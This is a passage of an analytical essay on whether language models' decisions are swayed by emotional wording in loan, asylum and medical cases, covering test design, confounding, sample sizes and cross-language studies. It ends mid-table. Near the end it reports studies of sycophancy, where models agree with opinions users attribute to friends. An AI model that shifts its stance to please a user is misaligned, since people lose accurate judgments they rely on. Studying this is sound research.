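For Brunswik, ecological validity was the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. For example, objects that appear higher up in a photograph tend to be farther away. In preliminary data from 12 magazine pictures, height in the picture correlated with distance at about 0.6, and brightness at only about 0.2. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) applies the idea to bail. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will abscond, and weak community ties, such as having no permanent home, are an imperfect cue.

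An observer may rely on a cue more or less than its validity warrants, so Brunswik's model includes a second correlation, cue utilisation. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* describes this as the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgment. Tests of emotional prompts measure something close to utilisation, because they show how far a language model's decisions follow the emotional text. Whether following it is a mistake depends on the cue's validity, which these tests set to zero.

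Hammond regards the modern use of "ecological validity", for whether a result holds outside the laboratory, as a corruption of the term. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* defends both meanings, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. That argument fits emotional prompts well. If hardship letters predict default at the bank but predict nothing in the test, the test differs from the bank in the relationship being studied.

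### When a hardship letter predicts default

Suppose 100 loan applicants send a hardship letter and 100 do not. Of the letter writers, 40 later default, compared with 20 of the others. A lender who knows nothing else should take the letter into account, because without it the best estimate of default risk is 30% for everyone, rather than 40% for letter writers and 20% for the others.

Now suppose the lender can also see who has missed payments in the past:

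| Applicants | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, letter | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Missed payments, no letter | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No missed payments, letter | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No missed payments, no letter | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Among applicants with the same payment history, those who write a letter default at the same rate as those who don't. Letter writers default more often overall only because more of them have missed payments.

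Comparing Brier scores shows how much each piece of information improves the predictions. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Predicting a 30% chance of default for everyone scores 0.21. Using only the letter lowers this to 0.20, and using only the payment history lowers it to 0.15. Using both also gives 0.15.

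Brunswik wanted researchers to leave cases intact and separate the variables in the analysis, for instance with a partial correlation, which measures how two things are related once a third is taken into account. In the example, the letter has a correlation of 0.218 with default and 0.408 with missed payments, and missed payments have a correlation of 0.535 with default. The part of the letter's correlation that missed payments cannot explain is

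0.218 − (0.408 × 0.535) = 0.

The method works here only because the lender recorded the missed payments. Without that data, the letter would appear to predict default by itself. A lender relying on it would then overestimate the risk of the 40 letter writers with clean records, putting it at 40% instead of 10%.

The example also makes decision drift harder to interpret, because a model that treats the letter as a warning sign will approve fewer letter writers, which could offset any effect of sympathy.

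### Does the text of real loan files add anything?

Studies of actual loans have produced conflicting results. *The value of text for small business default prediction* (Stevenson, Mues and Bravo, 2020) analysed 60,000 written assessments from a South American lender. The text alone predicted default surprisingly well, but adding it to standard data such as sales and previous credit did not improve predictions, as in the invented example. However, loan officers wrote these assessments, so the result is weak evidence about pleas from borrowers.

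Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, studied borrowers' own words on Prosper, a US website where individuals fund each other's loans. Here the text did improve predictions of default beyond those based on financial and demographic data alone. Borrowers who defaulted were more likely to have written about hardship, mentioned God and pleaded for help. Stevenson and colleagues call the gain modest, at 2.64% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above people who repay.

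This does not show that emotion itself predicts default. Netzer and colleagues point out that credit scores miss facts such as poor health or a new job. Words about hardship may reflect such facts. Their opening example has a similar problem. It compares two requests for $2,000 to repair a roof, from borrowers with identical finances. One borrower asks for help, mentions two "wonderful boys" and adds "god bless you". Netzer and colleagues estimate that this borrower is about eight times more likely to default than the other. But the other borrower claims to pay every bill on time, so the requests differ in evidence as well as tone.

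### What real records get wrong or leave out

Real records come with outcomes, but an outcome is not always a correct answer, as with the payments on consumer complaints. Stevenson and colleagues counted a loan as a default if payment was 90 days late within an 18-month period, so a borrower who stopped paying in the twentieth month would count as a success. If a test instead treats an officer's decision as the correct answer, and the officer gave in to pleading, a model would score well for giving in too.

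Random errors mostly make effects look smaller. If one in ten outcomes were recorded wrongly regardless of the letter, the 20-point gap in the example would shrink to 16. Errors related to the letter are worse because they can create false effects. Suppose the lender responds to some letters by postponing payments, which keeps a quarter of the letter writers' defaults out of the records. Among applicants with missed payments, the recorded default rate for letter writers then falls from 60% to 45% while the rate for the others stays at 60%, so the letter seems to predict repayment.

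Redaction is another problem because it can remove evidence while leaving emotion intact. Stevenson and colleagues' texts have every name, date, place and amount masked, which protects privacy but leaves one firm "requesting $????" to buy materials. "I am desperate" would be unchanged, while "my employer cut my pay by $900 in May" would lose the amount and the date. A model that reads redacted files therefore has less evidence relative to emotion than the original decision-maker had, so a test on such files might overstate the effect of emotion.

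Available cases are also a selected sample. Netzer and colleagues collected 122,479 loan requests but could analyse default only for the 19,446 that were funded. Their study understates the risk associated with pleading if lenders funded pleading borrowers only when the rest of the application looked strong, and overstates it if lenders funded some out of pity. This concern is realistic because Stevenson and colleagues cite research on two other lending platforms in which emotive language predicted who got funded but not who defaulted.

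The way researchers select cases can mislead even when they follow Brunswik's advice. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) selected 45 cases from 8,794 posts on AskDocs, using quotas for the kinds of symptoms people enter into symptom-checking apps. They left out posts longer than 1,000 characters, which probably removed many fuller personal stories. Two physicians decided how urgent each case was. Five language models available in 2023 matched the physicians' decisions on 67.6% of the real posts, compared with 57.8% accuracy on 45 standard cases written by clinicians.

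The published accuracy figures suggest that the models did better on the real patients' posts mainly because the mix of cases was different. The figures imply that the real posts included 2 emergencies, 30 problems for an ordinary appointment and 13 that people could manage at home, while the standard set had 15 of each. The models were good at recognising problems for an ordinary appointment and poor at recognising those that people could manage at home. If the standard set had contained the same mix as the real posts, the models' accuracy on it would have been 67.0%, which removes nearly the whole gap. This supports Brunswik's point that the mix of cases matters, but it gives no reason to think that realistic wording made the task easier overall.

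### Four partial remedies

A test can set an explicit rule for what counts as evidence. If only the credit score counts, the letter is irrelevant, however well it predicts default. But such a test leaves out decisions in which hardship is itself a ground for approval, as it was in Chun and Elkins's immigration cases.

Where no rule exists, researchers can hold expert judgment constant, as Gourabathina and colleagues did by keeping only cases on which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. This discards cases in which the new wording changed the experts' minds, whether it misled them or gave them a good reason to reconsider. The remaining set is cleaner but has fewer of the borderline cases where tone probably matters most. Experts can also be consistently wrong. If physicians tend to discount pain when a patient sounds anxious, they may discount it in both versions, and a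 model that takes the pain seriously will then be marked wrong.

A fact audit checks whether a rewrite changed anything relevant. It depends on agreement about what counts as a fact, but in Priest's audit of complaints the two checking models mostly flagged different texts. Some sentences also convey emotion and evidence in the same words. "I'm terrified, I've never had pain like this" expresses fear, but it also reports that the pain is new and severe. Rewriting it as "I have some pain" loses that information, while "this is the worst pain I have ever had" keeps it but still sounds distressed. If an auditor rejects every change of meaning, there may be no calm version of such a sentence that passes.

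Positive controls show whether a model responds to a decisive fact, which none of the other remedies can do. But they cannot show whether the emotional text was evidence, and the changed fact usually matters far more than the letter. In the loan example, missed payments raise the risk of default by 50 points, while the letter raises it by 20 at most. A model could respond correctly to the missed payments and still misjudge the letter. A more demanding control would change a fact with about the same predictive value as the letter.

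Brunswik expected hybrids of systematic and representative design to become more common, and a hybrid looks like the best compromise here. Researchers would sample real files and vary only the emotional wording within each one to measure how strongly the model uses that cue. Separately, they would use outcome data to estimate how much distress adds to prediction once the other facts are known, and therefore how strongly the model should use it. This second estimate will often be poor, for the reasons above, but without it nobody can tell an unwarranted reaction from a reasonable inference.

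### Should a model respond to emotion at all?

In lending, the case for ignoring emotional appeals is strong. Two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer, and a lender can rarely verify a story. Rewarding a moving letter favours people who write well or can get help. It also encourages everyone else to send one, and the letters become less informative as more people do.

Consistency is also a reason not to treat a letter as a warning sign, even when it predicts default. Doing so penalises applicants for being open about their troubles. In Netzer and colleagues' data, mentions of God and family were among the predictors of default. US law bars lenders from using most demographic characteristics directly, but a model that used such words could let religion or family circumstances affect the decision indirectly.

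Asylum and disability decisions are different because the personal account is often the main evidence. Refugee law protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, so a decision-maker who disregarded every expression of fear would ignore part of the legal test. A disability claim may depend on pain or exhaustion that does not show on a scan. In such cases, zero drift could be a fault. If an applicant adds that she no longer sleeps because the men who threatened her have found her new address, a model that dismisses the sentence as emotional misses evidence that she is in danger.

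Even here, a model can consider an account without reacting to how intensely the person expresses it. Some people describe terrible events in a flat voice, and others have a lawyer or a language model make their statement more affecting. A reasonable standard is that a model should take account of what distress reveals about the matter it has to decide, but give no further weight to the force of the wording once those facts are known. For an asylum claim, researchers could test this by describing the same events and fears in plain and in vivid language, then adding a third version that leaves out one of the threats. The first two versions should lead to the same decision, though the third may lead to a different one.

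The standard applies only to the decision. A lender can deny a loan under its rules and still respond to a desperate letter by offering a repayment plan or a call from a staff member. A test that records only "approve" or "deny" could give the same score to a model that responded to the distress and one that did not.

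## Do the effects of emotional wording carry over to other languages?

Nearly every test described so far is in English, and nobody appears to have repeated the most relevant ones in another language. The closest studies vary politeness, assign an emotion to the model in a game, or collect messages about distress. They give some evidence that a model's response to tone differs between languages, but they don't show whether hardship stories would sway a bank's model in Spanish or Japanese.

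There are reasons to expect the effects of emotional wording to differ between languages. In people, the effect of describing a choice as a gain or a loss seems to disappear in a non-native language, according to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). The usual explanation is that a foreign language creates emotional distance. The paper also suggests that part of the effect comes from word associations that are stronger in a native language. This second explanation could apply to language models too, since most have learned from far more English than any other language.

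### The language-by-framing interaction

The interaction is the drift in one language minus the drift in the other. If *e* is the approval rate with emotional text and *n* is the rate with the neutral control, then

interaction = (*e₁* − *n₁*) − (*e₂* − *n₂*),

where 1 and 2 stand for the two languages. Two invented examples show why overall approval rates are a poor substitute:

| Example | Language | Neutral control | Emotional version | Drift (points) |
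|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spanish | 30% | 32% | +2 |
| A | English | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| B | Spanish | 31% | 37% | +6 |
| B | English | 34% | 34% | 0 |

In example A, the approval rate is 10 points lower for Spanish speakers, but the drift is the same in both languages, so the interaction is 0. In example B, the approval rate over both versions is 34% in each language, so an audit of overall rates would find no difference between them. The interaction is 6 points, though, because telling a story raises approval only for Spanish speakers.

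### How many cases would a test need?

An interaction is expensive to measure because it combines four approval rates, each with its own random error. Suppose every rate is close to 34%, as in Chun and Elkins's main experiment, and each comes from *n* independent decisions. The standard error of the interaction is then √(4 × 0.34 × 0.66 / *n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction with a two-sided test at the 5% level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for *n* gives

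*n* = 4 × 0.34 × 0.66 × 2.8² / 0.03² ≈ 7,800.

That is 7,800 decisions in each of the four cells, or about 31,000 in total. Detecting a 3-point drift in one language takes a quarter as many.

Matched pairs greatly reduce the sample needed, because only pairs that flip add random error. At a flip rate of 2.9%, the rate in Chun and Elkins's main experiment, about 500 pairs per language would be enough. At 10%, it would take about 1,700. Each pair still has to be a different case.

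Running a few cases many times is no substitute for testing more cases. Nine cases run 870 times each would give 7,830 answers per cell, but repeats average out only the randomness in the model's answers, not the differences between cases. Suppose the interaction between emotional wording and language varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with unlimited repeats, nine cases would leave a standard error of 5 / √9, or about 1.7 points, which is too large to reliably detect an average interaction of 3 points. About two dozen cases would be enough.

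The 5-point figure is an assumption. The nine drifts in Chun and Elkins's main experiment had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, so clear-cut cases may need fewer, but cases that call for judgment probably vary more.

### Politeness in English, Hindi and Spanish

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of tone across languages. The researchers released PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts, with 100 for each of five levels of politeness in each of three languages. A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them. Five models each answered every prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after a rude one, producing 22,500 prompt-response pairs.

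Software gave each response a quality score from 0 to 1, the average of eight measures such as coherence, grammar and readability. None of the eight measures whether the answer is correct. These are the averages across models, calculated from the published results:

| Style of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but…") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
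| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know…?") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Bare command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

Mehta and colleagues analysed each language separately. The style of the prompt made a statistically significant difference in Spanish but not in English or Hindi. In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered instead. Their headline claim that politeness improves quality by up to 11% is based on this effect, and compares one model's answers after polite and rude conversations. Friendly prompts themselves had the lowest average score in English.

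The published averages allow a more direct comparison of the two languages, which is useful because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that they differ. Changing from friendly to challenging prompts raised the score by 0.086 in Spanish and 0.003 in English, an interaction of about 0.08. The interaction is positive for all five models, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.12 if the models count as the sample. Friendly and challenging prompts have the largest gap in Spanish, so choosing them probably exaggerates the interaction, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

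Within each language, the best tone also varied by model. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly prompts and Llama 3 with challenging ones. In Hindi, only two of the five models scored highest with deferential prompts, although Mehta and colleagues recommend deference for that language.

The bigger doubt is about the scoring. The readability measure is the Flesch formula, which was designed for English and gives lower scores to text with more syllables per word. With 20 words per sentence, a text averaging 1.5 syllables per word scores 0.60, while one averaging 2.0 scores 0.17. That difference would lower the overall quality score by 0.05, which is most of the 0.06 gap between English and Spanish. The tools for grammar, toxicity and relevance are also English ones, and Mehta and colleagues list no alternatives for Hindi or Spanish.

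If an English formula lowered every Spanish score by the same amount, the interaction would not change. But if friendly prompts produce longer words and more formal sentences, the formula could lower the scores of those responses more in Spanish than in English. The interaction in the scores is therefore probably real, but it may not reflect a difference in quality that a Spanish reader would notice.

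### An earlier test in English, Chinese and Japanese

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already varied politeness in three languages. It measured accuracy on multiple-choice exams using prompts at eight levels, from 1 (very rude) to 8 (very polite). The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Language | Level 8 (very polite) | Best score (level) | Level 1 (very rude) |
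|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | English | 60.0 | 60.0 (8) | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chinese | 20.9 | 23.4 (5) | 19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Japanese | 50.0 | 52.0 (2) | 44.8 |
| GPT-4 | English | 75.8 | 79.1 (4) | 76.5 |
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 29.7 | 30.6 (4) | 29.9 |
| GPT-4 | Japanese | 72.0 | 73.6 (4) | 71.2 |

Yin and colleagues concluded that the best level of politeness depends on the language. Their GPT-3.5 results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4, the stronger model, scored highest at level 4 in all three languages. GPT-4 was also less sensitive to politeness than GPT-3.5, and its scores at the most and least polite levels differed by less than one point.

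The drops for GPT-3.5 are hard to compare across languages. Between very polite and very rude prompts, its score fell by 8.1 points in English, 5.2 in Japanese and 1.3 in Chinese. But the questions were different in each language, and the Chinese scoring tool marked only some of the answers, so a perfect Chinese score would be well below 100 and differences between Chinese scores are smaller too. As a share of the polite score, the losses differ less, at 13% in English, 10% in Japanese and 6% in Chinese.

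Each politeness level also had only one wording per language. In English, GPT-4's score fell from 79.1 at level 4 to 73.9 at level 3, then rose to 76.6 at level 2. Politeness is unlikely to explain this fall and rise, so some of the differences probably come from the particular sentences used.

### Which direct tests exist?

Politeness is only a proxy for emotional appeal. "I would be grateful if you could reconsider" is polite and unemotional, while "my son is in hospital and you people don't care" is rude and full of feeling. A direct test would vary the emotion itself, in at least two languages. A search for tests of this kind, which may have missed some, gave these results:

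| Type of test | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Emotional stories in institutional decisions outside English | None |
| Emotion in games played in several languages | One study |
| Gain-loss framing compared across languages | None |
| Distress messages compared across languages | A few comparisons, none with a calm version of each message |

Some studies come close to testing this. *LLMs on Trial* varies details specific to Chinese courts, such as a party's household registration and whether they are penniless, but it does not vary whether the party tells an emotional story. Chun and Elkins included a prompt in broken English ("Please help. Very bad time. Anxiety bad."), which may resemble the writing of an applicant with limited English but is weak evidence of how models respond to an applicant writing in Chinese.

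Most research on framing still does not compare languages. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the gap between responses to gain and loss wording changes when models can look up more information first. The gap shrank in most models but rarely fell within the 10-point limit the researchers had set in advance. *FramingQA* (2026) tests framing in law, medicine and finance, but only in English.

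### Emotion in bargaining games

*EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024) tested how emotion affects language models' choices in games in English, German, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In the dictator game, the model divides a sum of money between itself and another player, who must accept the split. The researchers told the model that it was angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, and recorded whether it offered more or less.

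In English, German and Russian, anger lowered GPT-4o's offer, while fear and happiness raised it. Disgust and sadness raised the offer in English but lowered it in German and Russian. If this difference is reliable, the direction of an emotional effect can depend on the language.

The comparison between languages may not be reliable. The multilingual results give only the direction of each change, so a shift of a fraction of a point counts the same as a large one. Mozikov and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 five times on the dictator game, and the directions they published for English match the first run. In the other four runs, fear and sadness had the opposite effect. So two of the five directions depended on which run the researchers reported, the same number that differed between languages for GPT-4o.

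Effects are also hard to compare across languages because the offers start at different levels. Without an assigned emotion, GPT-4o offered 13% of the money in English, 42% in Russian and 48% in German. An offer of 13% has much more room to rise than one close to an even split, so the same emotion could easily move them differently. The GPT-4o results for Arabic and Chinese are identical for every game and emotion, which is almost certainly a copying error.

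Even a sound result would not show an institution how a model responds to applicants who describe their own emotions, because these prompts assign an emotion to the decision-maker.

### Distress messages to chatbots

Most tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis use one language. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 English conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's messages. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) covers only Chinese. Neither can measure how much emotional wording changes a response, because neither includes calm messages with the same facts.

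In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) built a test for Mexican Spanish and US English but did not compare the two. His results suggest that such a comparison would need many repeated runs. When he ran the identical test five times, even the steadiest of three models had scores ranging from 2 to 10 on a 10-point scale for one crisis measure, so a single run in each language could show a large gap unrelated to language.

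Two other studies do compare languages. *SPLIT* (2026) compares the empathy of models' replies to crisis scenarios in English and Ukrainian. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic differences between models' assessments of equivalent material in English and Chinese, for instance when they grade the severity of depression in social media posts. These are general differences in how models respond to distress in each language, comparable to the 10-point gap in example A above. They don't show whether the effect of emotional wording depends on the language.

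### Can the same plea exist in two languages?

To measure the interaction between emotional wording and language, a researcher has to write stories with the same emotional force in both languages. Otherwise the model will seem more sensitive in the language with the stronger story. Suppose the approval rate rises by 1 point for each step of emotional intensity in both English and Spanish. If the English story is at step 3 and the Spanish story is at step 5, the test will show a 2-point interaction even though the model is equally sensitive in both languages.

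Researchers usually check translations by back-translation. One translator puts the story into Spanish, another who has not seen the original translates it back into English, and the researcher compares the two English texts. This catches factual mistakes, such as a credit score of 638 changed to 683. It is poor at catching changes of tone, because a stiff, literal Spanish sentence may translate back into the original English sentence word for word.

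The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued in her 1999 book *Emotions across Languages and Cultures* that words such as "anger" and "sadness" are English categories, not universal ones, and that other languages divide up feelings differently. Literal translation of emotional wording fails for this reason. One of her main examples is the German *Angst*, which covers both fear of something specific and a vaguer dread. Translating "anxiety" as *Angst* in "I have been suffering from anxiety" may make the sentence stronger, while *Sorge* (worry) may make it too mild.

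In Japanese, the translator also has to choose a level of respect. Yin and colleagues describe separate honorific forms for raising the other person's actions, humbling one's own, and speaking formally in public. "Please help me" could become *tasukete*, which someone might shout while drowning, or *tasukete itadakemasen ka*, a deferential request. *Tasukete* sounds desperate but would be startling in a letter to a bank, where the deferential request would fit but sound composed. English does not force this choice, so any Japanese translation adds a level of respect that the English wording left unspecified.

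Some content survives translation. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people to write the moral of the same stories in 14 languages. Machine translation had no detectable effect on how similar their answers were. But a moral summarises the plot, and readers can extract it even if the translation loses all of the story's urgency. Tone matters more in mental health data, and *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) notes that earlier studies translated English datasets without systematically comparing results on translated and original texts.

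Native speakers can instead write the stories. Chacón Sartori's test uses indirect phrases that Mexicans in crisis might say, such as "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point any more"), and Mehta and colleagues avoided direct translations of English rudeness. The resulting texts sound more natural, but their content is harder to match across languages. A sensible compromise is to translate the facts exactly and have native speakers write the plea from an outline. The outline may also need to change, since a story about unaffordable hospital bills is more plausible in the United States than in Spain.

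### Checking that the stories are equally strong

Native speakers can then rate how emotional each story sounds. Existing studies have done only part of this. Yin and colleagues asked native speakers to rank their prompts by politeness, but a ranking gives only the order within one language, so the rudest Japanese prompt could be much ruder than the rudest English one. Mehta and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.83 (1 is perfect) among the people who sorted their prompts into categories. This shows that the categories were clear, but not that they were equally strong in each language. Working in English, Wu had a lawyer rate the emotional force and remorse of each defendant's statement from 1 to 5, but other readers may react differently.

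Ratings bring back the problem of measurement invariance, because a 5 from a Japanese reader may not mean the same as a 5 from an American. Under metric invariance, a one-point difference means the same amount in both groups. Scalar invariance also requires the same score to mean the same level. Matching an English story with a Spanish story because both were rated 5 out of 7 assumes scalar invariance, which is hard to establish. Metric invariance is enough if researchers instead use stories at several intensities in each language and compare how much the approval rate rises per rating point.

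Native readers of each language are a better choice of raters than bilingual people who rate both versions, though a few bilinguals could perhaps check the facts. People seem to respond less emotionally in a foreign language, as *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) notes in connection with moral judgments. A Spanish speaker with good English might therefore rate the English story as weaker even if English speakers find it just as moving.

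A test of loan decisions avoids the scoring problem that affects PLUM, because "approve" under a rule of 650 or higher means the same in any language.

### Can a model do the checking?

Using a model to rate the stories or grade free-text replies would be much cheaper, but its standards may also change with the language. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), Llama 3.2 rated the same gas leak report in six languages. It labelled the report critical in English and Indonesian, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. Human annotators were consistent overall.

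Models' ratings of feelings also differ between languages. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models asked which feelings are ideal gave higher ratings in English than in Chinese to both excited, positive states (4.52 against 4.12) and calm ones (4.93 against 4.72). If a researcher used such ratings to match English and Chinese stories, the matched stories could still differ in emotional strength.

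Giving the grader instructions in the same language as the text is not a dependable solution. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tested whether models can predict how people from different cultures react emotionally, found no reliable gain from matching the two languages. English instructions worked better in the two models it examined. This suggests keeping the grader's instructions in one language throughout, though doing so does not make the grader equally accurate on every text.

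Stricter grading instructions can reduce inflated scores. Chacón Sartori had the same model grade 57 conversations twice, once on a general scale and once against five yes-or-no criteria per measure. The general scale inflated the scores on 10 of 19 measures. A second model's scores on the general scale were within one point of the first's 93% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both models could be lenient in the same way. He did not compare the scores with clinicians' ratings.

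The most important check for the interaction is whether the grader's errors depend on language and emotion together. If a grader marks every Spanish reply one point too low, the error cancels when the neutral score is subtracted from the emotional one. But if it marks down only replies to emotional Spanish messages, emotional wording will seem to have a different effect in Spanish even when it doesn't. To detect this, native speakers need to grade a sample of replies from all four combinations of language and version (emotional or neutral).

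## What else changes in a model's behaviour when the language changes?

An English test of emotional prompts can mislead a hospital in Madrid or a bank in Beijing even if models respond to emotion the same way in every language. Recent studies give evidence that changing the language can change the rules a model applies, its baseline approval rate, and how well it understands the case. Most of these studies do not vary emotion, so the gaps they find between languages are not evidence that emotion affects models differently in each language.

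### Different rules

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models use when someone asks about a topic like unemployment insurance without naming a country. They wrote 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", with no mention of any country, statute or agency. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each prompt in both languages under three sets of instructions, giving 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response used.

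One set of instructions required a single answer. Under it, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. The figures below combine the published results for the American and Chinese models:

| Rules used in the response | English, no instructions | English, one answer required | Chinese, no instructions | Chinese, one answer required |
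|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Another country | 1% | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Several countries, or none in particular | 72% | 9% | 48% | 43% |

Requiring a single answer tripled the use of US rules in English but hardly changed the use of Chinese rules in Chinese. This matters for institutional decisions, because a model that must answer "approve" or "deny" cannot compare several countries' rules or ask which country's rules apply.

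The language of the question mattered much more than where the developer was based. The American models used US rules in fewer than 1% of their responses to Chinese prompts, and all seven models leaned in the same direction. The labels are fairly reliable, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 125 of 150 responses. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone caused the difference, because translation changes the wording slightly and the companies may add hidden instructions about location. Their prompts contain far fewer clues about location than a real letter, which would usually mention a city, a currency or a bank.

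Tests of emotional prompts can mislead if a model assumes different rules in different languages, because those rules determine whether a hardship story is relevant. Suppose a customer asks a bank to cancel a late fee. If the model assumes in English that the bank's rules make no exception for hardship, but in Chinese that they allow a waiver for illness, a story about a sick child should change only the Chinese decision. A test would then find an interaction between language and the story, even though the model had followed the assumed rules correctly in both languages.

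The story can also imply a country by accident. Unaffordable hospital bills suggest the United States, while a neutral passage about the weather suggests no particular country. If the model applies US law after the emotional version but not after the neutral control, the measured drift will include the effect of changing the law.

Stating the rule in the prompt, as Chun and Elkins did, should remove most of both problems. If an organisation relies on the model's own knowledge of the law, every version of a test case should at least name the country. That may not be enough, because Wang and Suresh did not test whether models still apply the rules associated with a language when the prompt specifies which country's rules apply.

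### Different starting points

Models can also apply the same instructions more strictly in one language than in another. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could flag conversations that stigmatised a person with mental health difficulties, using matched English and Chinese material. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 caught 54.7% and 44.1%. When either model flagged a conversation, it was right at least 92% of the time in both languages. The models therefore had a higher threshold for flagging stigma in Chinese, rather than more difficulty distinguishing it from other content.

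GPT-4o and Qwen3 also graded the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers took the majority answer from 30 runs for each post in each language. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was almost the same in English (44.6%) and Chinese (43.3%), so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed that it underestimated severity more often in Chinese.

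The same models answered questionnaires about attitudes to mental illness. GPT-4o scored higher for stigma in Chinese than in English on all seven measures, and Qwen3 did so on six, with no difference on the seventh. On a five-point scale of the shame attached to seeking help, for example, GPT-4o scored 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. The agreement across several questionnaires is better evidence than the very small *p*-values, which appear to come from treating 100 repeats of each question as independent answers.

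In the depression task, the drop in ratings in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe posts. Those posts probably contain the most distress, but people with severe depression also report worse symptoms, which should raise the rating, so the drop doesn't establish that distress counts for less in Chinese. Separating the effects of distress and symptoms would require a calm and a distressed account of the same symptoms in each language. The Chinese posts were also translations, and a translation that softened severe posts would produce a similar pattern. A different translation gave results in broadly the same direction, so the choice of translation tool is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

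Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found larger differences on a more political subject. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, sometimes during civil unrest or a natural disaster. Eleven models responded in eight languages, and GPT-4.1 graded their replies from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

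Most models endorsed the limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, changed the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Averages also differed a lot between models, ranging in Zulu from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for a Qwen model.

Small differences between the languages are hard to trust because the researchers used Google Translate for the scenarios and translated the replies back into English before grading them. A conditional rejection scores 2 and a conditional endorsement scores 4, so losing a hedge in translation could move a reply by two points. Even two people grading the same 100 replies gave identical scores only 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

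The people affected in these scenarios are unnamed and do not plead for anything, so the results do not show how a model would respond to a personal appeal. The results do suggest that a model may start from a more permissive position in Hindi than in English when it judges whether an official restriction is justified.

A difference in strictness cancels out of the interaction only if a story adds the same number of percentage points at every starting rate, which is unlikely when approvals are close to 0% or 100%. A story might instead multiply the odds of approval, which are the chance of approval divided by the chance of denial. In this invented example, it multiplies the odds by 1.65 in both languages:

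| Language | Approval with neutral control | Odds | Odds with story | Approval with story | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 62.3% | +12.3 |
| Chinese | 10% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 15.5% | +5.5 |

The interaction is 6.8 percentage points, yet the story has exactly the same effect on the odds in both languages. An institution should care about the percentage points, because they show how many applicants get a different decision. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is equally responsive in both languages should also look at the odds. Publishing all four approval rates lets readers calculate both measures.

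### Weaker understanding

A model that misreads the deciding facts may fall back on the tone of a message. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly in 98% of English cases and 85% of Hindi cases. In the rest it follows the tone, and a sad story raises the approval rate in those cases by 20 points. The overall drift is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points in English and 0.15 × 20 = 3 points in Hindi. This difference would matter to applicants, but the remedy would be to improve the model's Hindi. Positive controls in each language can detect the problem, because the model will also miss changes to the facts.

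The best evidence on competence comes from studies of sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three older models 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked for the model's own stance. The table shows how often each model agreed:

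| Language | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
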